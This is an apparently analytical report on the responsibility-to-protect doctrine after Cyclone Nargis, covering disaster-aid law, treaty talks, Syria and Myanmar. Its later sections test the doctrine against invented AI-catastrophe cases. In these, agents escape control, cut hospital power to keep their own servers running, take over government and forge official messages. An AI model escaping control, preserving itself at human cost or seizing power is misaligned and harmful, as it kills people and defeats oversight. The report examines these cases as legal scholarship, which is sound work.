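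In January 2009, eight months after the cyclone, Ban Ki-moon published the United Nations report *Implementing the responsibility to protect*. It divided the 2005 commitments into three "pillars": each state's duty to protect its own population, other states' commitment to help it do so, and a timely and decisive response if it manifestly fails.

Ban wrote that the doctrine applied only to the four crimes "until Member States decide otherwise". He argued that adding natural disasters, climate change or HIV/AIDS would weaken the agreement that governments had reached in 2005, and would stretch the idea "beyond recognition or operational utility". He wanted an approach that was "both narrow and deep", covering few crimes but allowing a wide range of measures.

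Ban was surely right that adding disasters would undermine the consensus, given how hard governments had found it to agree on four crimes. It is less clear that disasters would make the concept unrecognisable, since the 2001 Commission had included them in its first version. His point about practical use is better, because the early warning system he wanted would pick up signs of incitement and preparation for atrocities, and would be of little use against a cyclone.

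But Ban did not distinguish a government that handles a disaster badly from one that blocks aid. He left open the argument, which Evans had made and Ford later developed, that blocking aid can itself be one of the four crimes.

In July 2009 the General Assembly took up the doctrine for the first time since the 2005 summit. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, Ban presented his report on 21 July, and governments discussed it in an informal dialogue on 23 July and in plenary sessions on 23, 24 and 28 July. On 14 September, in resolution 63/308, the Assembly took note of the report and of a "timely and productive debate", and decided to continue considering the subject. Taking note of a report does not amount to endorsing it, so the Assembly did not formally adopt Ban's sentence about disasters.

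The lack of opposition is better evidence that governments accepted the exclusion of disasters. Junk searched the General Assembly's records for the two sessions after the cyclone and found nobody who still defended invoking the responsibility to protect over Nargis or natural disasters in general. Speakers who mentioned Nargis mostly cited it as a case where the doctrine did not apply.

Some of the reasoning against extending the doctrine to disasters was poor. At a parliamentary hearing at the UN in November 2008, participants heard that the doctrine was unnecessary in such cases because international humanitarian law already obliged Myanmar's government to care for its people. That law governs armed conflict, and there was none in the delta.

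In 2021 the Assembly voted to put the doctrine on its agenda every year, with a title that names only the four crimes. Under Ban's formula, member states could still agree to add disasters or some other danger to the list, but neither a Secretary-General nor a single foreign minister could do so by interpretation.

### More caution about the label

Nargis may also have made diplomats more cautious about invoking the doctrine, though the evidence is mixed. Junk found no clear sign in the Assembly's records that governments became more reluctant to invoke it, and they did so prominently over Libya in 2011. But in interviews, American and European diplomats told him that Myanmar, along with Kenya's post-election violence in the same year, had made them think harder about the effect of using the phrase "responsibility to protect".

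Thomas Matussek, the former German ambassador, said the Germans had learned from Myanmar that it was sometimes better to avoid the "responsibility to protect" label when trying to prevent atrocities. He recalled that whenever the United States argued in those terms, China, India, Russia and the developing countries' group at the UN opposed it. Junk concludes that the failed attempt made the doctrine's limits clearer without weakening it.

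### What the International Law Commission proposed

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts rules for states to consider, was meanwhile working on rules for protecting people in disasters, including the duties of their governments. Its members discussed Nargis during this work. The body is separate from the commission that wrote the 2001 report.

Junk quotes a summary of their debate given by Stephen Vasciannie of Jamaica on 1 July 2010. According to Vasciannie, most states accepted that the responsibility to protect did not justify intervention in disasters, because powerful states could abuse the idea "for their own purposes". He added that speakers had mentioned Myanmar "as a model to be avoided". Junk takes this as a comment on the attempt to invoke the doctrine, but it could equally describe the junta's refusal of aid. The rules the lawyers later wrote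 discourage both.

In August 2011 the International Law Commission provisionally adopted two duties for a state struck by disaster: to seek help and not to refuse it arbitrarily. Both appear in its final text, *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016). The articles define a disaster as a calamitous event that seriously disrupts the functioning of society through widespread loss of life, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage. The Commission included human-made disasters because it considered the line between natural and human causes artificial, but it excluded political and economic crises.

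The main rules for the affected state are these:

- It has a duty to protect people on its territory and to ensure that they receive relief. It also has the primary role in directing and supervising that relief (Article 10).
- If a disaster manifestly exceeds its own capacity to respond, it has a duty to seek help from other states, the UN or other organisations, as appropriate (Article 11).
- Outsiders need its consent to provide help, but it may not withhold consent arbitrarily. It must answer offers in good time whenever possible (Article 13).
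- It may attach conditions to the help it accepts, provided they comply with international law and take account of what the victims need (Article 14).

The effect of Article 13 depends largely on the word "arbitrarily". In its commentary, the International Law Commission explained that a refusal is not arbitrary if the state can and will cope by itself, if it has accepted enough help from elsewhere, or if the offer does not respect humanitarian principles such as neutrality. If a proper offer is the only help available, there is a strong inference that refusing it is arbitrary.

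The junta could probably have justified turning away American warships under this test, since it had some reason to question their neutrality. It would have had much more trouble defending its treatment of the World Food Programme and of aid workers stuck waiting for visas, because it could not cope alone and the help it had accepted from elsewhere was reaching only a minority of the survivors. These rules would not have required proof that Than Shwe meant to kill anyone or was attacking civilians, the elements that made the criminal case so difficult.

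### What other states may do after an arbitrary refusal

An arbitrary refusal of aid is an easier breach to prove, but it has weaker consequences. Even after such a refusal, the draft articles do not allow anyone to deliver aid without consent. Article 13 contains no exception to the need for consent, and Article 3 defines an assisting state as one that provides help with the affected state's consent. Under that definition, a government that dropped rice into the delta against the junta's wishes would not have been an assisting state.

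The draft articles also contain no penalties, so other states would have to rely on the general law of state responsibility. Under that law, a state that breaks an international obligation must stop the breach and repair the harm. Other states may protest, withdraw voluntary cooperation such as development aid, or sue if a court has jurisdiction.

An injured state may also take countermeasures, which means suspending one of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer, for example under a trade agreement. Countermeasures must not involve force. Lawyers disagree about whether a state that has not been injured may take them, which matters here because a government that refuses aid mostly harms its own people.

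A treaty might make a Security Council resolution somewhat easier to defend, because its sponsors could point to a broken treaty obligation on disasters, which France could not do in 2008. But the resolution would need the same number of votes and could still be vetoed.

### The treaty negotiation

The draft articles are not a binding treaty. The International Law Commission says they partly state existing law and partly propose ways to develop it. Governments disagree about which of the rules are already law.

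In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to turn the draft articles on protecting people in disasters into a binding instrument by the end of 2027. At a working group that autumn, several delegations welcomed the draft as a starting point, but some delegates wanted "greater emphasis on the role of affected States", according to the United Nations.

Governments then sent in amendments. The United Nations lists 26 submissions from a first round and 19 from a second, including several from groups of states. Britain, China, France and Indonesia, all members of the Security Council in 2008, took part. The United States submitted its proposals later.

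In its *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons*, China welcomed the idea of a treaty but asked for the ban on arbitrary refusal to be deleted. It called the clause highly ambiguous and warned that states could abuse it to interfere in each other's affairs. It also wanted the affected state to decide for itself whether a disaster exceeded its capacity and whether to seek help.

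Brazil's *Protection of Persons in the Event of Disasters* (2025) is in some ways more restrictive. Brazilian officials proposed that outsiders should need a request from the affected state as well as its consent. They wanted the preamble to say that disaster aid "may never justify, excuse or facilitate intervention" in a state's domestic affairs. They also wanted to remove the duty to seek help because they thought it implied that outsiders had a right to provide it.

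| Question | International Law Commission, 2016 | China | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state seek help if a disaster manifestly exceeds its capacity? | Yes | No, it may decide for itself | No, delete the article |
| May it refuse help arbitrarily? | No | Delete the ban | Replace the ban with a duty to give "due consideration" to protecting its people |
| What do outsiders need before they help? | Consent | Consent | A request and consent |
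| How strong is its duty to protect people and provide relief? | It must ensure both | No change to the strength of the duty | It must make its best efforts |

Doubts about arbitrary refusal extend beyond governments that want to be free to refuse aid. In footnotes, China cites objections or questions from Algeria, Argentina, India, Iran, Ireland, Israel, Malaysia, Russia and the United Kingdom, among others. British officials had pointed out that deciding whether to accept aid involves difficult economic, logistical and diplomatic judgements, which makes an arbitrary refusal hard to identify. Russia objected more fundamentally that the duty was moral and political, not legal as the draft had it. China had no reason to list the rule's supporters, so these footnotes can't show whether most governments support it.

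China has a fair point that "arbitrarily" is a loose word and that the draft names nobody to apply it. But instead of just fixing the definition, China would let the affected state alone decide whether it needs help and refuse it for any reason. A government in the junta's position would then be within its rights under the new treaty to refuse aid. It would still have a duty to protect its people, but other states would find it much harder to show that turning away a particular relief team had broken that duty.

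A working group met in April 2026 to combine the draft articles and the proposed amendments into one text. According to UN Transcripts' *Sixth Committee* (2026), its chair reported "in-depth, substantive and thought-provoking discussions" but no agreement on any article. Delegates sent the combined text to a preparatory committee that was due to meet from 31 August to 4 September. According to the United Nations, the negotiating conference will run in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if necessary. As of early October 2026, the ban on arbitrary refusal is still a draft, and its opponents have not yet had to vote on it.

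### Syria and aid across the border

The Security Council did eventually authorise aid deliveries without a government's consent, for Syria in 2014. The country had been in civil war since 2011, and the government was besieging towns that its opponents held.

The arguments resembled those of 2008. Two commentators in *The New York Times* called for the use of force to save starving Syrians. Junk heard similar ideas at the UN, but they lacked high-level support. Qu Xing, a Chinese scholar, cited Myanmar as proof that threatening governments with the responsibility to protect did not help.

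Luis Peral, an analyst at the European Union's security studies institute, suggested a way around the problem in 2012. He wanted governments to rely on a customary principle that deprived populations must receive basic necessities, "whatever the causes of such deprivation", and to leave any crimes for investigators to examine later. The Security Council would then not have to accuse a government whose cooperation it needs, and the principle would also cover disasters. But states have never promised to enforce such a principle together, so his approach would still have required the Council to find a threat to the peace.

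In February 2014, the Council's Resolution 2139 demanded access for aid, including across Syria's borders, and recalled that the laws of war prohibit starving civilians as a method of combat. In July, Resolution 2165 authorised UN agencies and their partners to use four border crossings after merely notifying the Syrian government. All fifteen members, including China and Russia, voted for it.

This was close to what Kouchner had asked for. It shows that the Council can override a functioning government's refusal of aid, which China had resisted in 2008, and that it can call a humanitarian crisis a threat to regional peace. But Syria was at war. Starving civilians is a crime in war, and refugees were fleeing in large numbers to neighbouring countries. The arrangement was also practical because the Syrian government had lost control of much of its border. Aid lorries could enter from Turkey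 without meeting its army, whereas relief teams in the Irrawaddy Delta would have met the junta's soldiers.

China still separates war from disaster in this way. In its treaty proposals, it accepted that the duty not to refuse aid arbitrarily was "increasingly gaining international recognition" in armed conflict, but doubted that the duty could simply be transferred to natural disasters. Although a person without food or medicine might not see the difference, Ban's 2009 report and the Syrian resolutions both maintain it.

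In February 2023 an earthquake killed thousands of people in north-west Syria, where the Council's authorisation by then covered only one crossing. A week later President Bashar al-Assad agreed to open two more, and the UN began to use them. The Council had already dispensed with consent there because of the war, but the UN still waited for consent to expand its response to a natural disaster. The authorisation lapsed that July, when Russia vetoed its renewal.

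### Myanmar's earthquake of March 2025

A catastrophic earthquake of magnitude 7.7 struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025. A different military regime now ruled the country, led by General Min Aung Hlaing, and it had been fighting a civil war since its coup in 2021. Like the junta in 2008, the regime asked for foreign help.

Eleven days later, the campaign group Human Rights Myanmar accused the military of obstructing that help. Its *Military's earthquake response a crime against humanity?* (2025) cited reports that the military was diverting aid from areas with strong opposition, particularly in Sagaing, Bago and Shan, and continuing air strikes despite a ceasefire. The group argued that this conduct might amount to murder, persecution and other inhumane acts. It called on governments to invoke the responsibility to protect, and on Britain to lead a Security Council resolution with targeted sanctions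 and a referral to the International Criminal Court.

The group has a stronger case for persecution than Ford could make about Nargis. He thought the junta had treated all the survivors alike, whereas the reports from 2025 describe the military withholding food and medicine from people it associated with its enemies. If these reports are accurate, it is also easier to argue that the military directed its conduct against civilians, which was one of the weakest points in the case over the cyclone.

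Other parts of the argument are less convincing. Human Rights Myanmar had to rely on reports from a country with internet shutdowns and press restrictions, and it accepted that the military might also lack the capacity to help. It treated the mistreatment of people after an earthquake as an attack almost by definition, without asking whether the state had a policy of attacking them. It also wrote of "another" crime against humanity, as if a court had already found one after Nargis.

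The group could cite France and the European Parliament as supporters of its position in 2008. For 2025 it named no government or UN body that shared its view, and it complained of weak international support.

Governments could have taken up the call without changing the rule about disasters. Air strikes on civilians during a civil war can be war crimes, and withholding aid from civilians because they live in enemy territory may be a war crime too. The responsibility to protect could therefore have applied to Myanmar in 2025 because of the war, even without the earthquake.

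However, Human Rights Myanmar expected too much from recognising a crime against humanity. It wrote that this would "compel" other governments under the doctrine to increase aid and make sure it arrived. Under the 2005 text, those governments would still have decided case by case whether to take collective action, and China and Russia could still have vetoed it.

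## Whether an AI catastrophe could be one of the four crimes

Governments now read the responsibility to protect as covering a disaster only if somebody commits one of the four crimes during it. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause disasters that are harder to classify than a cyclone. An AI catastrophe is mass death or the collapse of essential services caused by AI systems. People might cause one deliberately, or it might follow from a loss of control, in which a system acts against the will of its developers and operators and they cannot reliably stop it. Unlike a storm, an AI system that cuts off a city's electricity may be carrying out a plan, in which case the resulting deaths look more like killing, even if no human wanted them.

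No government, UN official or scholar appears to have proposed or rejected applying the doctrine to such a catastrophe, so the analysis of the cases below is this report's own. The closest discussion is a short passage in Grimal and Pollard's article on self-defence, *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2023). They ask whether states should one day protect robots from people, in the extreme case from genocide, and mention harm to humans by robots only as "the more obvious fear". They also suggest that a state whose AI systems forecast an atrocity might act in advance if the Security Council did not. This doesn't fit the 2005 text, because it bypasses the Council and a forecast cannot show manifest failure.

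### Four invented cases

All four cases are invented. They take place in an imaginary country at peace.

- **Case A.** AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escape their developer's control and disable hospitals and the power grid. The government tries everything it can to stop them and fails. Thousands of people die.
- **Case B.** The same thing happens, but ministers hide it and refuse foreign help, knowing that many people will die as a result.
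- **Case C.** The government uses AI systems to identify members of a minority and to direct the drones and police units that kill or imprison them.
- **Case D.** AI systems have taken over the functions of government. They pay the army, issue its orders and control communications. Ministers keep their titles, but nobody receives their instructions.

One line of argument would keep the doctrine out of any AI catastrophe that nobody intended:

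1. The responsibility to protect applies only to the four crimes.
2. Each of those crimes needs a perpetrator who is capable of guilt.
3. An AI system is not capable of guilt in law. The Rome Statute reaches only natural persons, meaning human beings.
4. No human being is guilty of the deaths either.

If all four premises are true, there is no crime and the doctrine does not apply. The last premise, which is easy to overlook, is what separates case A from case B.

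### Whether there has to be a crime

The drafters repeated the list of four crimes so often in 2005 that it is hard to deny the doctrine requires one of them. But the crime need not have happened yet, because the 2005 commitments include prevention.

Suppose the blackout in case A leads politicians to blame a minority for it, and crowds start gathering outside that minority's shops. Other states could then offer help under the doctrine, because they would be trying to prevent an atrocity. In his 2009 United Nations report, Ban Ki-moon wrote that the threshold for such preventive help was lower than for a response to manifest failure. The AI systems would matter only as the cause of a dangerous situation, much as a drought might. If the blackout killed people but caused no hostility between groups, it would give other states no reason to invoke the doctrine.

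### Whether a crime needs a guilty person

The 2005 text does not specify who has to commit the crimes, so a state must protect its population from them whoever the attacker is. Ban accepted that non-state actors can commit them. He gave the example of Sierra Leone in 2000, where Revolutionary United Front rebels attacked civilians and UN peacekeepers, and a British-led force helped protect the capital with the government's consent. In December 2012, when the Security Council authorised an African force against the armed groups that held northern Mali, it referred to the Malian authorities' primary responsibility to protect the population.

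Alexander and Simon write in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (October 2026) that the non-state actors from whom a state must protect civilians "would likely include AI". Extending the reasoning about armed groups to AI agents is fairly safe in human rights law, which they are discussing, but riskier under the 2005 text.

The example of the Revolutionary United Front shows that the perpetrator need not be a state, but not that a crime can have no perpetrator. The group consisted of people, and a UN-backed court convicted three of its leaders in 2009. Murder and genocide are defined partly by intent, and a death that nobody intended is an accident or, at worst, negligence. The United Nations' page on the doctrine describes a commitment to end "the worst forms of violence and persecution", which are things that people do to other people.

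Child soldiers are a useful comparison. The ICC cannot try anyone for an act committed before the age of eighteen, but a massacre by child soldiers would still clearly be a crime, because adults had recruited and sent them. Without those adults, it would be much less clear what crime remained.

The doctrine could apply before anyone had identified the perpetrator. In the first week of case A, foreign governments might be unable to tell whether the agents had escaped or a terrorist group was directing them. If a group was directing them, the killings could well be a crime against humanity. Under Ford's standard of a reasonable basis for belief, evidence of human direction could be enough to invoke the doctrine, but a mere possibility would not.

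The case for a crime without a guilty mind is slightly stronger for ethnic cleansing, because no treaty lists its mental elements. If AI agents drove every member of an ethnic group out of a province, the result would look exactly like ethnic cleansing. But prosecutors would have to charge it as genocide, a war crime or a crime against humanity, all of which require a guilty mind.

### Whether an AI system could be guilty

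Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the ICC has jurisdiction only over natural persons, so it cannot try companies or software. This rule limits one court's jurisdiction and is not part of the definition of murder or genocide. Governments did not adopt the Statute's definitions when they endorsed the responsibility to protect in 2005, and they could create another court with wider powers. In 2014 the African Union adopted a protocol that would let an African court try companies for international crimes. Judges could infer a company's intention from its policies, and its knowledge from information divided among its staff. Very few states have ratified the protocol, but it shows that lawyers can attribute intention and knowledge to something other than a human being.

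Attributing intent to an AI system would be harder than attributing it to a company, whose knowledge is ultimately in the heads of its employees. But some systems might leave evidence of something very like intent. For example, an agent in case A might cut off a hospital's electricity to keep its own servers running. Investigators might later find that it had recorded a prediction that patients would die, and had compared this plan with others before going ahead. If a court found such a record in a human suspect's diary, it would need little more evidence of intent.

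Some philosophers would say the same of the agent, since it represented the deaths and took them into account when choosing the plan. Others think awareness requires conscious experience, or that blame makes sense only for someone who can understand why killing is wrong. Courts have never had to choose between these views. In many realistic failures the question would not arise, because the system would have misclassified the hospital as a low-priority building.

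Alexander and Simon consider a future in which the law might recognise some AI systems as natural persons. They distinguish natural persons, who have fundamental rights that no state may revoke, from companies, which a state creates and can dissolve. They write that the usual criteria for natural personhood are sentience and the capacity for self-governance, and they judge that today's large language models do not meet them. They do not call for such rights now or recommend building systems that would qualify.

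If a state did recognise an AI system in this way, prosecutors could argue that "natural persons" in the Rome Statute had come to include it. They would probably lose, because the governments that negotiated the treaty in 1998 meant human beings, and judges must interpret the definitions of crimes strictly. The age limit would be another obstacle, since a recently built system would be under eighteen. Recognising the system as a person would also not settle whether it had intended anyone's death. The premise that AI systems cannot be guilty is therefore sound for now, but it could become false if the systems or the law changed.

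### Developers and officials

Even if the AI system cannot be guilty, its developers might be. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) reports that in 2022 more than a third of the AI researchers who answered a survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Developers could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. But a company that released a system it believed had a one-in-ten chance of escaping control would be reckless, and recklessness falls well short of the virtual certainty that the ICC requires.

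A prosecutor would also have to prove an attack on civilians and a state or organisational policy to commit it. A company might count as an organisation. When ICC judges authorised an investigation in Kenya in 2010, the majority thought a group qualified if it was capable of acts that violate basic human values, while one judge thought it had to resemble a state. But a company that sells unsafe software usually does so to make money, and it would be hard to treat that as a policy of attacking civilians.

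After the first deaths, managers who know that their system is killing people and can switch it off, but don't, come much closer to murder by omission, particularly since they created the danger. In a loss of control, though, they cannot reliably stop the system, and the law does not punish people for failing to do the impossible. They may still be able to help in smaller ways, such as warning hospitals to disconnect or giving investigators the system's access codes. If they knowingly withheld that help to protect the company, they could be criminally responsible for particular deaths without having launched any attack on civilians.

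Commanders are sometimes liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, but this rule is of little use here because Article 28 of the Statute requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. An official who supervised an AI system would be liable only for what he himself did or failed to do.

### Case A: the government tries and fails

No one in case A has committed any of the four crimes. The agents can't be guilty, the developers did not intend the deaths, and the government has done its best. There is no armed conflict that could make the deaths war crimes. The authorities are manifestly failing in the ordinary sense, because they can't keep the electricity on, but that failure is not one of the four crimes. Case A might have qualified under the 2001 report, at least under its general threshold of large-scale loss of life from a state's inability to act.

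Governments lose little by leaving case A out as long as the affected country asks for help, because foreign engineers need only an invitation. The omission becomes a problem if the agents are running on computers in another country that will not switch them off. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that harmful AI systems will not stay within one jurisdiction, and that it may be "impossible to link them to a specific jurisdiction at all".

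The 2005 agreement was meant for national authorities that fail to protect "their populations". The country with the computers running the AI may be protecting its own population well while people die across the border. Even if the killings were a crime, it would be odd to accuse that government of manifest failure. The victims' own government is failing to protect them, but it would be absurd to impose sanctions on it.

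Chesterman proposes global bans on weaponised or uncontainable AI, with an international agency to enforce them. A government that broke such a ban would violate international law, but that violation would not in itself be one of the four crimes, so the doctrine would still not cover case A.

### Case B: the government hides the disaster and refuses help

Case B resembles Cyclone Nargis, with the runaway agents in place of the storm. The question is whether the ministers' response is a crime against humanity. Neither a cyclone nor runaway agents that no human directs are an attack in the legal sense, so the attack would have to be the ministers' own conduct.

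Some of that conduct is active. If the health minister tells hospitals that the fault is routine and will be over in an hour, and doctors therefore do not move patients who depend on ventilators, she has done more than fail to help. Turning away medical teams at the airport is also an act. Prosecutors could charge murder for patients whom the truth or foreign help would have saved, and other inhumane acts for the suffering that the refusal added.

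The example assumes the ministers know that many people will die. Such knowledge was disputed in 2008, so the ministers' intent is much easier to establish than Than Shwe's. A real government would say it had expected to restore power by morning. Investigators would need its internal messages, and some of these might be on the failed systems.

It would be harder than in the delta to prove that refusing some kinds of help caused harm, because food saves hungry people but foreign engineers might have been no better than local ones at stopping the agents. The government could also argue that it was keeping spies out of its power grid and AI laboratories, which is a more legitimate concern than the junta's fear of aid workers. Neither argument would justify turning away generators, medicine or doctors. Under the International Law Commission's draft articles, refusing such help might well be arbitrary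 even if it was not criminal.

The legal elements that were weak in 2008 would also be weak in an AI case. Ministers who want to avoid embarrassment or protect a secret programme are not obviously directing an attack against civilians, and their policy is secrecy. Prosecutors would need the same argument as against the junta, that knowledge of mass deaths turns such a policy into an attack. Their case would be considerably stronger if the ministers restored power everywhere except in a province that had voted against them, because the ministers would then be choosing their victims.

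### Case C: the government uses AI against its own people

The doctrine already covers Case C. The AI systems are weapons or tools, and the people who order their use or knowingly assist are guilty. The systematic killings are a crime against humanity, and also genocide if the government intends to destroy an ethnic or religious minority. The policy is the government's own, and the national authorities are the attackers.

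The difficult cases are those in which officials left more of the decisions to the machine. A minister might tell an AI system to end the unrest in a city without expecting it to shoot people. The first deaths might not be murder on his part. But if he reads the reports and leaves the system running, the later deaths are much easier to attribute to him, because he knows what it will do next.

Persecution does not have to involve killing. A government could use AI to identify believers of one faith and shut them out of hospitals, jobs and bank accounts. Routine surveillance would not be enough, but shutting people out in this way may be persecution if it deprives them severely enough of their fundamental rights. The Rome Statute also requires a connection with another listed act or crime.

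The doctrine's main weakness in case C is practical. Ban wrote in 2009 that these crimes are usually the result of "a deliberate and calculated political choice", and that atrocities on the scale of Rwanda require propaganda and mobilising many people. He wanted the UN to watch for such preparations. He also praised "ordinary people who refuse to be complicit". A government with enough armed drones might need less incitement and fewer willing killers, so the UN could have fewer warning signs to detect. There would also be fewer soldiers who might refuse to fire.

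### Case D: officials have lost power to AI systems

It is unclear in case D who the "national authorities" are. The ministers are the recognised government, but the AI systems, which have no legal standing, control everything. When the official authorities are absent, the law of state responsibility treats the conduct of people who exercise government functions as the state's, but that rule too refers to a "person or group of persons".

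If the systems run the country without harming anyone, the doctrine does not apply. The transfer of power might be alarming, but losing control of a government is not one of the four crimes, and neither is a military coup. If soldiers or officials knowingly carry out killings on the systems' orders, they can be guilty, and the case becomes similar to case C.

The gap appears when the systems kill without human help. Suppose they stop food deliveries to a region because feeding it interferes with some goal, and direct machines to prevent people from leaving. From the outside, this has nearly every feature of a crime against humanity, including the scale, the organisation and a ruling power carrying out a plan against civilians. It lacks only a human who intends the deaths. Saying that nobody is committing a crime seems far more artificial here than it does for the failing hospitals in case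 A.

Governments could close the gap in two ways. They could apply the 2005 list of crimes based on what happens to the victims, regardless of who is guilty. This would be tempting in an emergency, but it would separate the crimes from their legal definitions and make it easier to include ordinary disasters too. Governments could also agree to amend the commitment, as Ban's 2009 formula allows. That would be more honest but probably much slower.

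The powerless ministers may still be useful, because a recognised government can ask for international support even after losing power. Ban thought that a state should receive such support if it could not meet its responsibility because of "capacity deficits or lack of territorial control". Haiti's exiled president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, supported outside action against the officers who had overthrown him, and the Security Council authorised a force in July 1994. In case D, foreign governments would have to make sure that a message from the ministers was genuine, because the systems controlling communications could forge a request for help or a refusal of it.

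According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, the legal scholar Jon Truby has asked how negotiations with an escaped AI system might work and who could legitimately speak for humanity. Answering these diplomatic questions would not settle whether the system can commit a crime.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
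| Possible crime | None | Crime against humanity, by murder or other inhumane acts | Crime against humanity, perhaps genocide or ethnic cleansing | None, unless people take part |
| Perpetrator | None | Ministers who lie and refuse help | Those who order or knowingly assist | Only human collaborators |
| Attack on civilians | No, in law | Arguable | Yes | In appearance, if the systems kill |
| Policy | None to attack | Secrecy, perhaps amounting to an attack | Yes | A plan, but not by people |
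| Guilty mind | None | Yes, because the ministers know many will die | Yes | None that the law recognises |
| National authorities | A government that is doing its best | The ministers | The attackers | Recognised ministers without power |
| Within the doctrine? | No | Arguably | Yes | Not without a new reading or a new agreement |

### A state's duty to protect people from AI

A government can have a legal duty to protect people from AI systems even where the responsibility to protect does not apply. Alexander and Simon derive such a duty while arguing that legal rights for future AI systems would not rule out a compulsory off-switch. They argue that the law could treat a reversible shutdown much as it treats quarantine or pre-trial detention. To weigh an AI system's rights against human safety, they first have to establish what humans are entitled to.

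They start from the rights to life and security in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They add the ban on genocide, from which no state may exempt itself, and Osman v. United Kingdom, a 1998 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on when a state must protect people from being killed by private individuals. They conclude that states must protect humans from AI "as individuals, as members of communities, and as a species".

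The argument for extending genocide to the killing of the whole species is weak, because an AI system that killed everybody might not be aiming at any of the groups that the Genocide Convention protects. The right to life would still cover those people. The Osman case also offers only limited support. A teacher had stalked a pupil and killed the boy's father. The judges asked whether the police "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to life, and found no breach of the right to life.

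Druzin and colleagues provide a firmer basis. They point out that the threat need not come from a human being, because the European Court has applied the duty to mudslides in the Russian Caucasus. They extend the duty to "a misaligned rogue AI system", so their argument works whether or not such a system is a person. They also argue that states must regulate private companies, because those companies have no direct obligations under international human rights law.

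They also argue that the risk need not be immediate. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats". In a complaint against Australia, it considered rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead but did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. The duty to act against uncertain future dangers is therefore less settled than the duty to act once people are dying.

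On this view, the government in case A may have broken its obligations before the first hospital failed, if it had ignored foreseeable risks for years. The government in case B has broken them much more plainly. Other states do not gain a right in either case to send in soldiers, or even engineers, without consent. Nobody took the mudslide judgment to mean that foreign rescue teams could enter Russia uninvited. Victims can complain to a court or committee that has jurisdiction, and the state may have to pay compensation.

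Alexander and Simon derive a duty that each state owes to people. They write that states would have "a responsibility to protect humans", which sounds like the 2005 doctrine, but their derivation does not give others a power to intervene when a state fails. Ban also distinguished the 2005 commitment from states' other duties, writing that it was not meant to detract from their "much broader range of obligations" under international law. Myanmar's rulers had duties to the cyclone's survivors in 2008, but Kouchner had no right to impose aid.

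Outsiders would have a better legal claim if the harm crossed a border. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state is responsible for threats to life that start on its territory and reach people elsewhere. If one country allowed runaway agents to operate from its data centres and they killed people in another, the second country could say that its rights had been violated. No foreign government could say that about the delta in 2008. The second country could demand that the first shut the agents down and pay for the damage. It would not need the responsibility to protect to do so, and the doctrine would give it no extra means of enforcing the demand.

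## Whether the other objections of 2008 would hold in an AI emergency

Even if an AI emergency involved one of the four crimes, the Security Council would still have to approve any coercive action under the doctrine. Governments could then repeat their other objections of 2008, about the threat to the peace, the choice of forum, the risk of a pretext and the effects of pressure. A permanent member could also threaten a veto again.

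The cyclone was already over when Kouchner spoke on 7 May 2008, and outsiders could only relieve its effects. Runaway AI agents, however, may go on doing damage until somebody stops them, and the people able to stop them may live in an unharmed country.

| | Cyclone Nargis | A loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm falls | Almost entirely in Myanmar | Possibly several countries at once |
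| How outsiders learn of it | Journalists, aid agencies, satellite pictures | A company's internal records, and whatever the victims detect |
| Help that survivors need | Food, clean water, medicine, transport | Much the same, if essential services fail |
| What would end the danger | Nothing, since the storm had passed | Shutting the systems down |
| Who could do that | Nobody | Mainly the developer and whoever runs the computers, if anyone can |
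| What the government may fear from foreign help | Soldiers, spies and loss of political control | Loss of military and commercial secrets |

### A danger that crosses borders

The strongest support for China's argument about peace was that almost all the hunger and disease stayed inside Myanmar. AI agents can break into a foreign network without anyone crossing a border, and they may be able to copy themselves to computers abroad. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council in September 2026 that it faced a danger "that does not respect the borders we defend", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. If runaway agents were disabling hospitals in five countries, and each government suspected another of having sent them, the Council could hardly call the emergency a domestic matter.

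The Council would have to consider how much harm the agents were doing as well as whether they had crossed a border, since email fraud crosses borders every day. If the agents harmed only the country where they were built, the case would be much closer to the cyclone.

The best precedent for calling an AI emergency a threat to the peace is Resolution 2177, which the Security Council adopted in September 2014 on the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. According to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2177*, the resolution determined that the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" threatened international peace and security. The Global Observatory says that the resolution had a record 134 co-sponsors and that the Council had never before declared a health issue to be such a threat.

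The Council's response to Ebola is a more useful precedent for AI than Somalia in 1992 or Rwanda in 1994, where the suffering accompanied a war. A virus has no intentions and commits no crime, and the Council dealt with Ebola without invoking the responsibility to protect. It could treat AI agents that no human directs in the same way. It would therefore have the power to act in case A, where the government tries to stop the agents and fails, even though the doctrine does not apply there. Ebola had some connection with armed conflict, because Liberia and Sierra Leone had emerged from civil wars about a decade earlier and the Council worried that the outbreak would undermine their stability. An AI emergency in a settled country would lack that connection, though an attack on power grids might create another.

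However, the Council did not coerce any government in 2014. The presidents of the three worst-hit countries had asked for help, and Resolution 2177 did not invoke Chapter VII. According to Science's *U.N. Security Council passes historic resolution to confront Ebola*, the Council called for more health workers and supplies and urged states not to isolate the three countries. The vote was unanimous, which was surely easier to achieve because no member had to override a government. The resolution found that the outbreak threatened the peace, the same finding Article 39 requires before coercive action, so it is now harder to argue that only violence can do so. But the resolution gives little indication of whether members would impose measures on a government that refused help.

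Covid-19 is a less encouraging comparison. The Council adopted its first resolution on the pandemic, Resolution 2532, on 1 July 2020, more than three months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. China and the United States spent much of that time quarrelling over whether the resolution should mention the organisation. The Council would probably respond to an emergency that began in an American or Chinese AI laboratory more as it did to Covid-19 than as it did to Ebola.

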